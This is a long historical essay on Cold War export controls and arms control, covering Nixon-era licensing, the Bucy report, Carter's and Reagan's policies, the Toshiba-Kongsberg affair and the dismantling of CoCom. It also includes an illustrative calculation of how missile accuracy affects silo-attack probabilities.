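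These papers show which arguments reached Nixon, but not which persuaded him. Allied pressure is the most likely explanation, since he had refused the French proposal a year earlier and little else in the case had changed. Samuels discusses the role of circuits in strategic weapons but does not mention SALT, though the first agreements were two months away. Officials had good reason to ask then whether a treaty would make the technology more or less important to withhold, but the memorandum contains no sign that they did. This is some evidence that the two policies were independent, but it is not conclusive, because several attachments are missing and Nixon and Kissinger may have discussed the connection privately.

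The decision did not reflect a general loss of faith in export denial. Nixon ordered a review of CoCom the same day. Irwin's *Study of the COCOM System* reports that all the participating agencies agreed the system had been effective and had contributed to deterrence, though they worried about keeping the other members' cooperation.

GAO's account of the grinders leaves more room to speculate that the Moscow summit affected the outcome. The summit came between the recommendation to refuse and the decision to approve, and much of the evidence about foreign suppliers had been available beforehand. But GAO does not say who reopened the case or connect the decision to anything Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on.

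Even if the summit led to looser controls, arms control may not have been the reason. Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a statement of "Basic Principles" there, which led to six major commercial agreements in 1972 and 1973, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974). A wish to expand trade would explain the licences as well as an arms treaty would. GAO found only one case in which officials tried to trade a licence for Soviet concessions. The licence was for gear-cutting machines, which Nixon approved in 1971, and the officials wanted help with the Vietnam War rather than limits on missiles.

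The general state of US-Soviet relations does seem to have influenced licensing. In 1978 the Defense Department objected to the sale of technology for coating engine parts, because the Soviet Union could use it in military jet engines, but then agreed to a compromise. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government revoked the licences on the basis of essentially the same information, because it was no longer willing to accept the risk.

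### From products to know-how

Washington kept some export controls tight even at the height of détente. In March 1974 the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) limited the power of computers that communist countries could buy under an "easy access" procedure. The same policy ruled out selling the Soviet Union integrated-circuit equipment or the know-how for making computers, according to the Council on International Economic Policy (1976), a White House body. The United States adopted this ban in the same year that it agreed with Moscow to halve the number of missile interceptors.

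A group of industrialists and officials soon argued for making this distinction the basis of the whole system in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). It is usually called the Bucy report after the group's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments. Four panels studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than the products themselves.

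The panels reasoned that a finished product gives its buyer little beyond the use of it, because taking it apart rarely shows how to manufacture it. A buyer who learns the manufacturing process can make many products and improve on them, and the seller can never take that knowledge back. The panels ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Complete factories ready to operate, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked near the top, while trade exhibits and sales of products without detailed instructions ranked near the bottom.

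The report recommended tight controls on the most effective kinds of transfer and on "keystone" equipment, such as a machine that completes a production line and lets the rest of it work fully. To free officials for this work, it proposed that the government approve most product sales quickly and drastically shorten the CoCom list.

The panels did not expect controls to preserve every American lead. They thought the rival would gradually overcome a lead built on many small improvements through its own efforts and the normal spread of knowledge, so officials should ask how much time a refusal would gain. If a lead came from a breakthrough, the panels thought officials should withhold every key element.

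The Defense Science Board also distrusted buyers' promises to use products only for civilian purposes. The computer system that Washington licensed for the Kama River plant in 1975 shows why. The Defense Department wanted the American supplier's staff to stay on site and report how the plant used the machine. The company refused to let its staff collect this information for the government because the Soviet authorities might charge them with spying. Under a compromise, a plant representative would write monthly reports and the company would countersign them. GAO later tried to check which safeguards the licence contained, but the Commerce Department could not find the licence.

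By the Bucy report's standards, the decisions of 1972 were a more serious loosening than is apparent from the figures for exceptions. The Polish sale transferred the ability to mass-produce circuits, and the grinders and milling machines were manufacturing equipment. The report's proposals would have shortened the list and made requests for exceptions rarer, even while tightening the embargo on the technology that the panels considered most important. Computers fell somewhere in between. The panels wanted close scrutiny of those sold with detailed operating instructions, because buyers learn about software and the management of complex systems by running a large machine.

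The allies were less convinced. Some CoCom governments told OTA that they had no legal authority to control know-how, as opposed to equipment. Many European officials also thought it was impossible to separate a technology from the product that embodied it, and that trying would make CoCom's problems worse.

American opinion was also divided. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) describes three positions. Supporters of détente wanted to embargo only a small category of military technology, because they thought trade would help build a lasting peace. Opponents expected the rivalry to continue and wanted to deny the Soviets help wherever possible. A middle group thought the controls worked if they delayed Soviet acquisition of important technology or made it more expensive, whatever the prospects for détente. Only the first group believed that better relations reduced the need for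 export denial. The middle position gave no reason to tighten or loosen controls after a treaty.

Carter's decisions were also inconsistent. In July 1978 he refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, two months before signing SALT II, but a French firm eventually won the contract.

The Export Administration Act became law on 29 September 1979, about three months after Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty. In the act, Congress endorsed the Bucy report's recommendations and called for controls to shift from finished products towards know-how, keystone equipment and complete factories. The act also authorised controls on commercial goods and technology that would contribute significantly to an adversary's military strength.

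Historians disagree about whether the act loosened or tightened controls. Marks treats it as the culmination of a decade of relaxation, while Wallerstein and Snyder connect it with worsening relations from 1978 onwards. Both readings have some basis. The shift in focus from finished products to know-how helped exporters but also meant stricter control of the transfers that the Defense Department feared most.

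Neither account connects the act with SALT II, and the act's timing can be explained without it. Congress had already revised the law in 1974 and 1977, and the recommendations it adopted were three years old. OTA later reported that parts of the act had proved hard to interpret or carry out. Officials had less than four months to apply the act before Carter suspended technology licences for the Soviet Union in January 1980.

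## How could the INF and START treaties be signed while controls stayed tight?

In the 1980s American presidents tied export controls to Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Poland, and later to the military threat from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Because the controls were not tied to progress on arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union could sign the INF Treaty in 1987 while the embargo stayed in place. START I is less puzzling, because CoCom's members had already agreed to drop about two-thirds of their dual-use controls when Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991.

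### The reversal of January 1980

Carter and his advisers dealt with export controls and SALT II at the same National Security Council meeting on 2 January 1980. The two-and-a-half-hour meeting also covered Iran, Afghanistan and a planned visit to China. In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter then announced that the government would license no high technology or other strategic goods for the Soviet Union "until further notice". He also held back 17 million tons of grain that Moscow had ordered, restricted Soviet fishing in American waters and asked the Senate to put off SALT II.

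Nothing in the record of these decisions suggests that Carter tightened controls to make up for losing the treaty, and officials connected the two decisions only through the invasion. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, noted after the meeting that the administration would keep calling SALT important "irrespective of the tone of our relationship with the Soviet Union". The treaty would stay on the Senate's calendar, but nobody would press for a vote. The White House announced the delay on 3 January and added that Carter still thought ratification was in the country's interest.

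SALT II was already in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Rowny, a retired general who took part in the talks and opposed the resulting treaty, recalled that it had about 55 votes in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds it needed, and had been "dead in the water for several months." Rowny was not neutral, but if his count is roughly right, the invasion tightened export controls in 1980 much more than it hurt the treaty's prospects.

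### "No exceptions"

Carter's order covered only American licences. To close off other suppliers, Washington persuaded its CoCom partners not to propose any exceptions for the Soviet Union while Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 report on export controls. Washington could have vetoed each request, but the agreement avoided a dispute with an ally over each one.

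The policy applied only to the most advanced category of controlled goods, which needed a true exception. Even in that category, Washington exempted some medical equipment and spare parts for products already sold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1990).

Trade in controlled goods therefore continued. Between 1987 and 1989 the Commerce Department approved 69% of applications to export to the Soviet Union, worth $2.6 billion. It formally refused only 4%, but it returned another 24% without a decision. The share returned for all destinations in 1989 was 7%. Commerce officials told GAO that many of the returned applications were for goods in the top category, and that companies preferred a returned application to a refusal on their record. The policy restricted know-how most tightly. A former senior Commerce official said that the policy and a CoCom rule on manufacturing technology together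 amounted to a virtual embargo on microelectronics technology throughout the 1980s.

The policy also cost the allies fairly little in lost exports. Raanan (1991) reports in *For Whom the Bell Tolls* that even at the height of détente, between 1971 and 1975, exceptions made up less than 1% of CoCom countries' exports to communist states. Exporters lost more than this if the policy discouraged them from seeking business, but the sales it directly blocked were probably too small to make the allies fight it for nine years.

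Washington dropped its "no exceptions" policy in May 1989, 17 months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty and almost a year after it took effect. GAO gives the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan as the reason. The withdrawal began in May 1988 and was due to finish by 15 February 1989, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The policy change was modest at first, with Washington approving only about $1.3 million of exports in the top category from June to December 1989.

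### Reagan's directive of 1983

Reagan's officials had reasons to tighten controls that had little to do with treaties. A Soviet double agent code-named Farewell had given French intelligence Moscow's list of the Western technology it wanted between 1979 and 1981, with the budget for each target. Wallerstein and Snyder found the resulting evidence of leaks "quite compelling". In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Over the next three years its members added semiconductor-making equipment, robotics, software and some machine tools to the embargo, and lifted controls on simpler computers. By Raanan's figures the embargo list still shrank, to 124 items in 1985, so its length remained a poor guide to how strict the controls were.

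Reagan also used export controls to punish Moscow for events in Poland. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, he blocked sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and tried to apply the ban to foreign companies that used American parts. Britain and France responded with laws that stopped their firms from complying. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, the same month he announced an agreement with the allies on East-West trade.

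Two months later he set out his overall policy in the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), a secret directive known as NSDD-75. It directed the government to contain and eventually reverse Soviet expansion, encourage political change inside the Soviet Union, and negotiate agreements that served American interests. Competition with Moscow, especially over the military balance, was to remain "the primary focus".

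Under military strategy, Reagan paired export controls with American weapons programmes. The United States would exploit its own advances in military technology and tighten control over the technology it passed on. Under economic policy, he told officials to seek additions to CoCom's list, more uniform licensing and better enforcement. He placed arms control under relations with Moscow, beside diplomatic talks and cultural exchanges. The United States would negotiate when talks served its security, and only for verifiable cuts to equal levels that left room for its planned new weapons. Agreements were "not an end in themselves", but they could improve security in combination with efforts to maintain the military balance.

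Reagan thus tied both policies to American military strength but not to each other, and the directive seems to present them as separate means to the same end. He did not argue that denying technology would make Moscow more willing to sign a treaty, or that a treaty would make denial more worthwhile.

Reagan came closer to treating the policies as complements in a passage about the allies. He wrote that to build a lasting Western consensus, Washington and its allies had to take account of each other's concerns. He then called for a serious effort to negotiate arms agreements and for a unified approach to East-West trade. This looks like a bargain in which the allies would get arms talks and Washington would get tighter trade controls. But Reagan did not say that one was conditional on the other, and he may simply have been listing matters on which the alliance needed to agree.

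Elsewhere in the directive he worried about the opposite effect. A badly handled summit might make relations appear to be improving when Soviet conduct had not changed, and so "further stimulate unilateral Allied initiatives toward Moscow". If those initiatives included trade, progress in talks would have weakened the embargo, making arms control and export denial substitutes. The directive therefore contains hints that the two policies could be either complements or substitutes, and in both cases the effect depends on the allies rather than on Moscow or the weapons themselves.

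In one directive, Reagan tied any loosening of the controls to Soviet behaviour. If it improved, he was prepared to consider "carefully calibrated positive economic signals", but these could not alter the basic direction of policy. He did not list an arms treaty as grounds for such a signal. In the same directive he continued a policy of much freer technology transfer to China, which had signed no strategic arms treaty with the United States but was a useful partner against Moscow.

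### The same officials on both tracks

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy, worked on both arms control and export controls until 1987. As an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, he had reportedly drafted most of the 1974 law that tied Soviet trade status to emigration. At the Pentagon, his office took over export controls from officials who were also responsible for developing technology and were less enthusiastic about restricting it. In *Richard Perle (2021)*, a blog post, a former State Department official recalls spending much of an early career dealing with this office on technology transfer and nonproliferation. On Perle's initiative, the Pentagon set up the Defense Technology Security Administration to consolidate its reviews of export licences.

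In June 1983 Perle argued for export denial by telling a congressional panel that every new Soviet weapons system Americans saw owed something to Western technology, and that Moscow was acquiring that technology to shift the balance of power. In this testimony, as Wallerstein and Snyder quote it, he did not say that treaties made the problem better or worse.

He had a reputation as an obstacle to arms control. NZPA-Reuter's *Arms control critic quits*, a news report on his resignation in March 1987, calls him a strong critic of past superpower agreements. Yet he had been the leading advocate of the "zero option", Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own. The INF Treaty grew out of that offer. He evidently judged treaties by their terms. An official who wanted military advantage over Moscow could favour both a treaty that abolished Soviet missiles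 and an embargo that slowed Soviet weapons programmes.

Perle's position raises the common-cause problem again, because officials who distrust Moscow will probably want tight controls and object to most treaties. Wallerstein and Snyder attribute the speed of the change partly to the political skill of Perle and others, and partly to unusually close agreement among Reagan, his National Security Council staff and the Pentagon. But those shared beliefs don't explain everything, because the "no exceptions" policy outlasted Perle's time in office by two years.

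### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the INF Treaty

In early 1987, export controls looked likely to loosen for reasons unrelated to arms control. A National Academies panel had just published an estimate that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, and both Congress and the administration were ready to reconsider them. Two months later, news broke that Kongsberg and Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary had sold milling machines to the Soviet Union, which used them to make quieter submarines.

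The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which could have cost the company up to $4 billion a year in sales, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Furious members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. In July Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, flew to Washington and called Toshiba's sale an "unforgivable criminal act", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says* (1987).

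The administration wanted to direct anger over the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair towards the control system as a whole, and argued in a September 1987 statement that the problem went beyond the two firms (Reagan Library, 1987). When Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than three months later, reform of export controls had already stalled. The Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported in November that the affair might push policy back towards a harder line. Wallerstein and Snyder conclude that it ended any serious talk of relaxation for the rest of Reagan's presidency.

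Congress then worked on the treaty and the penalties at the same time. In April 1988 congressional negotiators agreed to bar Toshiba from government contracts and its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, from the American market, both for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988) reports that Japan thought this would violate trade agreements. In May the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. The penalties became law in August as part of a large trade act. The executive order that carried them out, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, barred federal agencies from buying from two Toshiba and two Kongsberg companies for three years, with some exceptions.

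The final penalties were milder than those the Senate first voted for, because they let the parent company keep selling to American consumers. The trade act also loosened many export controls. Congress told the administration to end national security controls that only the United States maintained, exempted most medical equipment from controls, and removed some licence requirements for trade within CoCom. It wanted to punish violations of the allied embargo while relieving American exporters of rules that their competitors did not face.

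This period is the hardest to reconcile with the view that treaties replaced export denial. Nearly the same majority of senators voted to punish a breach of the embargo and to approve a treaty with the country that had benefited from the breach. Gorbachev signed even though CoCom was refusing all exceptions for Soviet buyers, so denial was not a decisive obstacle to an agreement. Washington may still have got less from the negotiations because of it.

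The period is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that each policy was worth less when the other was in place. The milling machines mattered for submarines, which the INF Treaty did not cover, so the treaty gave nobody a reason to care less about the machines. GAO's licensing figures do not separate out goods useful mainly for intermediate-range missiles, so they cannot settle whether that claim is true.

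"No exceptions" was also slow to respond by design, because its end depended on Soviet troops leaving Afghanistan. Gorbachev's government was already working on a withdrawal. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed it on 21 January 1987, according to the National Security Archive's *End of the Cold War in Europe* (1998). The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, favoured a partial withdrawal and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, a complete one. The treaty and the withdrawal were both part of Gorbachev's wider change of policy, but the withdrawal took longer because a treaty can be signed in a day. The army did not finish leaving until 1989, and the strictest controls stayed in place until then.

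### Why the controls came down

Governments lifted the controls in stages between 1989 and 1994. Officials gave reasons at each stage, but an arms treaty was not among the main ones.

| Date | Step | Main reasons officials gave | Arms control at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | Washington ends "no exceptions" | Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan | INF Treaty in force; strategic talks about to resume |
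| July 1989 | Commerce Department frees many desktop computers | Exports; futile restrictions | START talks under way |
| June 1990 | CoCom cuts its list by a third | Change in Eastern Europe; a smaller military threat | START talks continue |
| May 1991 | CoCom agrees a "core list", halving the remaining controls | A changed strategic situation; the spread of technology | START I two months from signature |
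| November 1993 | Members agree to close CoCom | The end of the Cold War | START I signed but not in force |

In the month that the "no exceptions" policy ended, Bush welcomed the return to strategic arms talks and offered better trade terms in the same speech. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Bush Speech*, the trade offer depended on freer Soviet emigration, so even when Bush discussed trade and arms control together, he did not make one a condition of the other.

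Commercial pressure had been building for years. The Commerce Department estimated that American firms would have won about $2 billion of Soviet orders for petroleum equipment and services between 1979 and 1985 if they had kept their usual market share, but they won $170 million. According to Physics Today (1989), when the department freed many desktop computers from export controls in July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher argued that this would help a competitive industry and strengthen the control system by removing rules that many scientists and businessmen thought foolish. Time described a rift within the administration over the plan.

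Bush ordered a full review of COCOM policy in January 1990, two months after the Berlin Wall opened. In the White House's *COCOM Policy towards Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union* (1990), he wrote that the military threat from the Warsaw Pact was changing and that the threat from Eastern Europe seemed to have diminished. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which Western technologies the Pact's most important missions required, and how larger sales would affect its forces and NATO's. He asked the intelligence agencies how well East European governments could protect the technology they bought.

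The military chiefs had to estimate the value of export denial while START I was being negotiated, but Bush did not ask whether limits on missiles raised or lowered that value. This omission is some of the best evidence that officials treated the two policies as independent, although the studies may have raised the question.

In May 1990 Bush proposed eliminating 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list and narrowing 13 more (White House 1990). He wanted a new core list to replace what remained, with "higher fences around fewer goods". CoCom's members went somewhat further the next month and cut the list by a third. They agreed on the core list in May 1991. The White House (1991) said the goods still on it were essential to preserving the gap between Western and Soviet-based weapons, and that the Gulf War had shown this gap to be critical. Because START I capped the number of weapons,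 it would have been a natural reason to protect the West's lead in quality, but the White House cited the war instead.

Comparing countries is a stronger test of whether treaties caused the relaxation than official explanations are. If they had, the Soviet Union should have benefited first and most, because it was the only embargoed country with strategic arms treaties with Washington, but it benefited least. China could already buy more advanced goods than the Soviet Union. In 1990 Washington proposed better access, including to modern fibre optics, for East European countries that adopted safeguards against resale, but withheld this from Moscow. Hungary later became the first country to leave CoCom's list of targets, and the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Relaxation of Restrictions on Exports* credited its democratic transition and its safeguards. East Germany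 was a special case because, as the National Academies pointed out, its merger with West Germany meant that a CoCom member faced the prospect of an embargo against part of its own economy.

The INF Treaty and progress towards START I may still have contributed indirectly to the "changed strategic situation" that officials cited, by helping to convince them that Gorbachev meant what he said. But the timing of the easing and the differences between countries fit the revolutions in Eastern Europe much better. Controls fell fastest for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had left communist rule without signing any strategic arms treaty.

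The Soviet collapse cannot explain the earlier steps either, because the Soviet Union still existed when CoCom agreed on the core list. The withdrawal from Afghanistan ended the "no exceptions" policy. The break-up of the Warsaw Pact and the spread of computers and other technology account for most of the cuts in 1990 and 1991. The collapse in December 1991 explains only the last step, when the members stopped applying the remaining third of the controls as a joint embargo.

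## Did each policy do something the other could not?

Export denial and arms control could have complemented each other, because the treaties limited how many missiles the Soviet Union had while CoCom withheld technology that would have made them better. Some American officials used treaties to steer the competition towards fields where the United States led, but there is little sign that they counted on export controls to protect that lead. Denial probably delayed the Soviet Union by only a few years in the technologies that mattered most.

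### Numbers and quality

The Interim Agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not missile accuracy or the number of warheads per missile. Both countries deployed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Time's *Busload of Megatons* compares such a missile to a space bus that releases its warheads over one target after another.

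Accuracy matters most in an attack on missile silos, because a hardened silo can survive all but a very close explosion. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance r of it, and that misses scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

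P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

The table uses this formula with an illustrative r of 300 metres and assumes that 85% of warheads work.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Chance with two warheads | Warheads needed for an 85% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 10% | 19% | 18 |
| 400 m | 27% | 47% | 6 |
| 220 m | 62% | 85% | 2 |

Without a limit on warheads, a government whose missiles have a CEP of 400 metres can threaten silos as effectively as one with a CEP of 220 metres by building three times as many warheads, so better accuracy only saves it money. If a treaty limits it to two warheads per enemy silo, it can expect to destroy fewer than half of the silos, and it cannot raise that share to 85% without better accuracy or much more powerful warheads. Denying it accuracy technology is therefore more valuable with the treaty than without it, which makes the two policies complements.

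More powerful warheads are a poor alternative to more accurate ones. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows only with about the cube root of its power, so halving the CEP (the median miss distance) does as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

MIRVs weaken this argument for SALT I, because they let a country add warheads without adding launchers. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. By 1978–79 it had more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 MIRVed missiles, while its force of intercontinental missiles stayed at about 1,400. The Soviet Union could therefore compensate for poor accuracy by adding warheads under the launcher cap, and export denial did not stop it from acquiring MIRVs.

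The argument fits the later treaties better. SALT II barred both countries from adding warheads to existing missiles. Soviet planners had earlier considered putting as many as 38 warheads on a missile that carried 10, and 18 on one that carried six, though Podvig thinks they may have dropped the idea simply because it was impractical. START I capped warheads directly, so it should have made export denial more valuable than any earlier treaty did. Yet CoCom's members agreed to halve their remaining controls two months before Bush and Gorbachev signed it. The Soviet threat was shrinking by then, so the timing does not refute the argument, but policymakers were evidently not acting on it.

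### Arms control as competition

In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer (2018) argues that American officials wanted the treaties to divide numbers from quality in this way. He describes two successive American strategies for offsetting Soviet conventional strength. The first depended on having far more nuclear weapons, and it was failing by the early 1970s as the Soviet Union approached equal numbers. The second depended on better weapons, which American leads in electronics, precision manufacturing and computing made possible. Treaties helped the second strategy by stopping Moscow from answering better American weapons with more Soviet ones.

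Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, privately told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could stay ahead by making its Minuteman missiles more accurate at very little cost, because "we have the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union".

Maurer finds a similar pattern in the later treaties. The INF Treaty banned only land-based missiles, so the United States could keep developing cruise missiles for its stronger air and naval forces. START I required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest missiles and cut its throw weight, the total load its missiles could carry, by nearly half. The United States, which had smaller and more accurate missiles, did not have to make similar cuts.

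Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) provides the most detailed evidence, from the making of the ABM Treaty. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American technology to produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union's. But in August 1969 the first phase of the American system passed the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Laird and Packard decided that Congress would not pay for all 12 planned sites, and they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised. When they later thought Congress might fund four, they pressed for a treaty that allowed the United States four sites for every Soviet one.

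Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal limits. The officials who wanted an advantage still secured terms that allowed research to continue and either country to withdraw.

The competitive motive was one of several in the administration. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to ban them. Kissinger wanted an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In Maurer's account, the treaty succeeded because it gave Rogers and Smith immediate limits and gave Laird and Packard time to develop better technology.

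Laird's strategy depended on the United States keeping its technological lead. If Soviet engineers had acquired American guidance and computing technology, equal limits on numbers would have left the United States with no advantage, and larger Soviet missiles might have given the Soviet Union one. Supporters of competitive treaties therefore had good reason to support export controls as well.

Maurer does not make that connection. Neither of the 2018 essays discusses CoCom or export controls. *Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer 2021) advises Washington not to limit technologies in which it has a decisive lead. It sets American leaders three tasks, none of which is withholding technology from rivals: to compete vigorously in some military technologies, to make arms control part of long-term strategy, and to keep alliances strong.

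Three government papers, Samuels's 1972 memorandum on integrated circuits, Reagan's 1983 directive and Bush's 1990 order for a review of CoCom, do not connect the two policies in this way either. Lind and Mastanduno report a link in the opposite direction. Citing an interview with a Carter administration official, they write that State Department officials sometimes favoured easing export controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms limits.

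Laird may have taken the embargo for granted, since CoCom had existed for more than 20 years. But a technological lead can also last because the leader keeps innovating, or because the rival makes poor use of what it buys and steals. Denial complements a treaty only if it makes the lead last longer than it otherwise would.

### The grinders and Soviet missile accuracy

If denial protected the American lead in accuracy, lapses in denial should have narrowed it. The usual example is the sale of machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which Washington licensed in 1972. Missile guidance relies on gyroscopes, and flaws in their bearings can make them drift.

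Lind and Mastanduno write that the grinders likely helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. They cite Gustafson's 1981 RAND study, *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, which says the sale "may have been" a case of an import filling a gap in an otherwise mature technology. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report on export controls, mentions the grinders as an example of keystone equipment, of which even a few machines can matter.

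Podvig compared American beliefs about Soviet accuracy with Soviet records from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

| Soviet missiles | Development began | Entered service | CEP in Soviet records | American estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles | 1969–70 | 1974–75 | 650–700 m | 470 m, later 400 m |
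| Upgraded MIRVed missiles | 1976 | 1979 | 350–430 m | 220–280 m |
| R-36M2 and silo-based RT-23UTTH | 1983 | 1988 | 220 m | — |

The missiles were therefore much less accurate than American intelligence believed. They may have been even less accurate in wartime, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while Soviet and American missile bases were 8,000–9,000 kilometres apart. In 1985 American analysts revised their accuracy estimate for one upgraded missile, the SS-19, from about 220 metres to about 390, which matches the Soviet figure.

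The timing suggests that the grinders could have helped. The first MIRVed missiles were already in development when Washington licensed the sale, but work on the upgraded versions began four years later, and most of the improvements were to the guidance system and the section that releases the warheads. The CEP fell by about 40% between those two generations. But accuracy had been improving before the sale too. A missile that entered service in 1971 had a CEP of 960 metres. The CEP also fell by more than 40% in the generation after the upgraded missiles, although development of that generation began in 1983, when CoCom was refusing all exceptions for Soviet buyers.

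Podvig does not mention the grinders, so the figures do not show whether the grinders contributed. The figures do show that any contribution fell well short of what Americans feared. In 1981 American intelligence thought that two Soviet warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo could already destroy 75–80% of the silos, and that the share would reach about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates from the Soviet figures that even in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

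The same records raise a different difficulty for the division of labour. Soviet planners may not have wanted accuracy very badly, in which case withholding guidance technology achieved less. They put more effort into missiles that could survive an attack and still launch. They developed a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, considered deploying it, and shelved it in 1980.

The embargo is more likely to have had an effect on electronics. Soviet nuclear tests in the late 1970s showed that electronic components were the missiles' weak point under radiation. Engineers had to redesign the guidance systems, which was costly, mainly because radiation-hardened components performed worse and were less reliable. It took them until 1985–86 to finish most of the work. Podvig does not blame the embargo for these problems, but microelectronics was among the fields CoCom restricted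 most tightly.

### How much did denial achieve?

Export denial could complement arms control only if it had some effect. Most specialists have concluded that CoCom caused some delay, but they disagree about how much. Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it slowed Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was judging a policy he had helped to run, and his figure seems to describe the whole lead, not just the part due to the controls.

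The CIA was less satisfied, reporting in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for military purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the CIA expected the Soviet bloc to try harder to acquire computers, lasers, radars and complete industrial processes for microelectronics.

In 1985 the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Mountain's figure for 1978 was already lower, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation unless the two estimates measured different things. Still, if leaks narrowed the gap, the controls that held probably kept it wider than it would otherwise have been.

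The National Academies panel, which reviewed the intelligence itself, was sceptical of such calculations. It was unconvinced by another Pentagon study from 1985, on how much technology transfer had saved Moscow and cost the West. The panel judged that the Soviet Union was about 5–10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be catching up.

The gap persisted even though the controls leaked badly. According to documents Farewell gave the French, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of all requests. By Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items they obtained were subject to export controls. That share stayed much the same in the early 1980s, after the controls tightened. The panel warned that Soviet officials had an interest in exaggerating their success.

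Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the Western technology it obtained. Managers had production quotas to meet, and installing new technology put them at risk. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. In one case, plant managers made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite the instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet system did more than CoCom to hold the country back.

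Gustafson agreed about most of Soviet industry, where internal obstacles "dwarf" the effects of even the strictest embargo. But he made an exception for high-priority sectors, especially military ones, in which Soviet engineers were already skilled and learned well from foreign technology. Strategic missiles were in one of those sectors. Poor absorption was therefore less of a barrier for a missile design bureau than for a chemical works, which gained little from Western equipment. This left more for export denial to add in missile technology.

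But the military sectors also relied least on trade. Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that espionage did more for Soviet military strength than either smuggling or legal purchases, and the panel noted that export controls do not solve that problem.

The evidence suggests that export denial delayed Soviet military microelectronics by perhaps a few years and had a smaller effect on the overall technological gap. These estimates cover only what denial achieved on its own. None of these specialists compared its value with and without a treaty, so their estimates cannot show whether the treaties made the delay more useful.

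### Did the American lead make Moscow build more?

A lasting American lead could also have made arms control harder by pushing Moscow to build more or larger missiles and to reject treaties that would prevent it from doing so. If export denial had this effect, the two policies were closer to substitutes.

Maurer provides some evidence for this. Moscow rejected early American proposals that would have preserved an American advantage. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons while the United States kept its own and promised to disarm eventually. The Soviet Union accepted a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 only after it had caught up in them. In the 1970s it resisted limits on missile size, and for a time its larger missiles, which could carry more warheads, made up for American improvements in quality.

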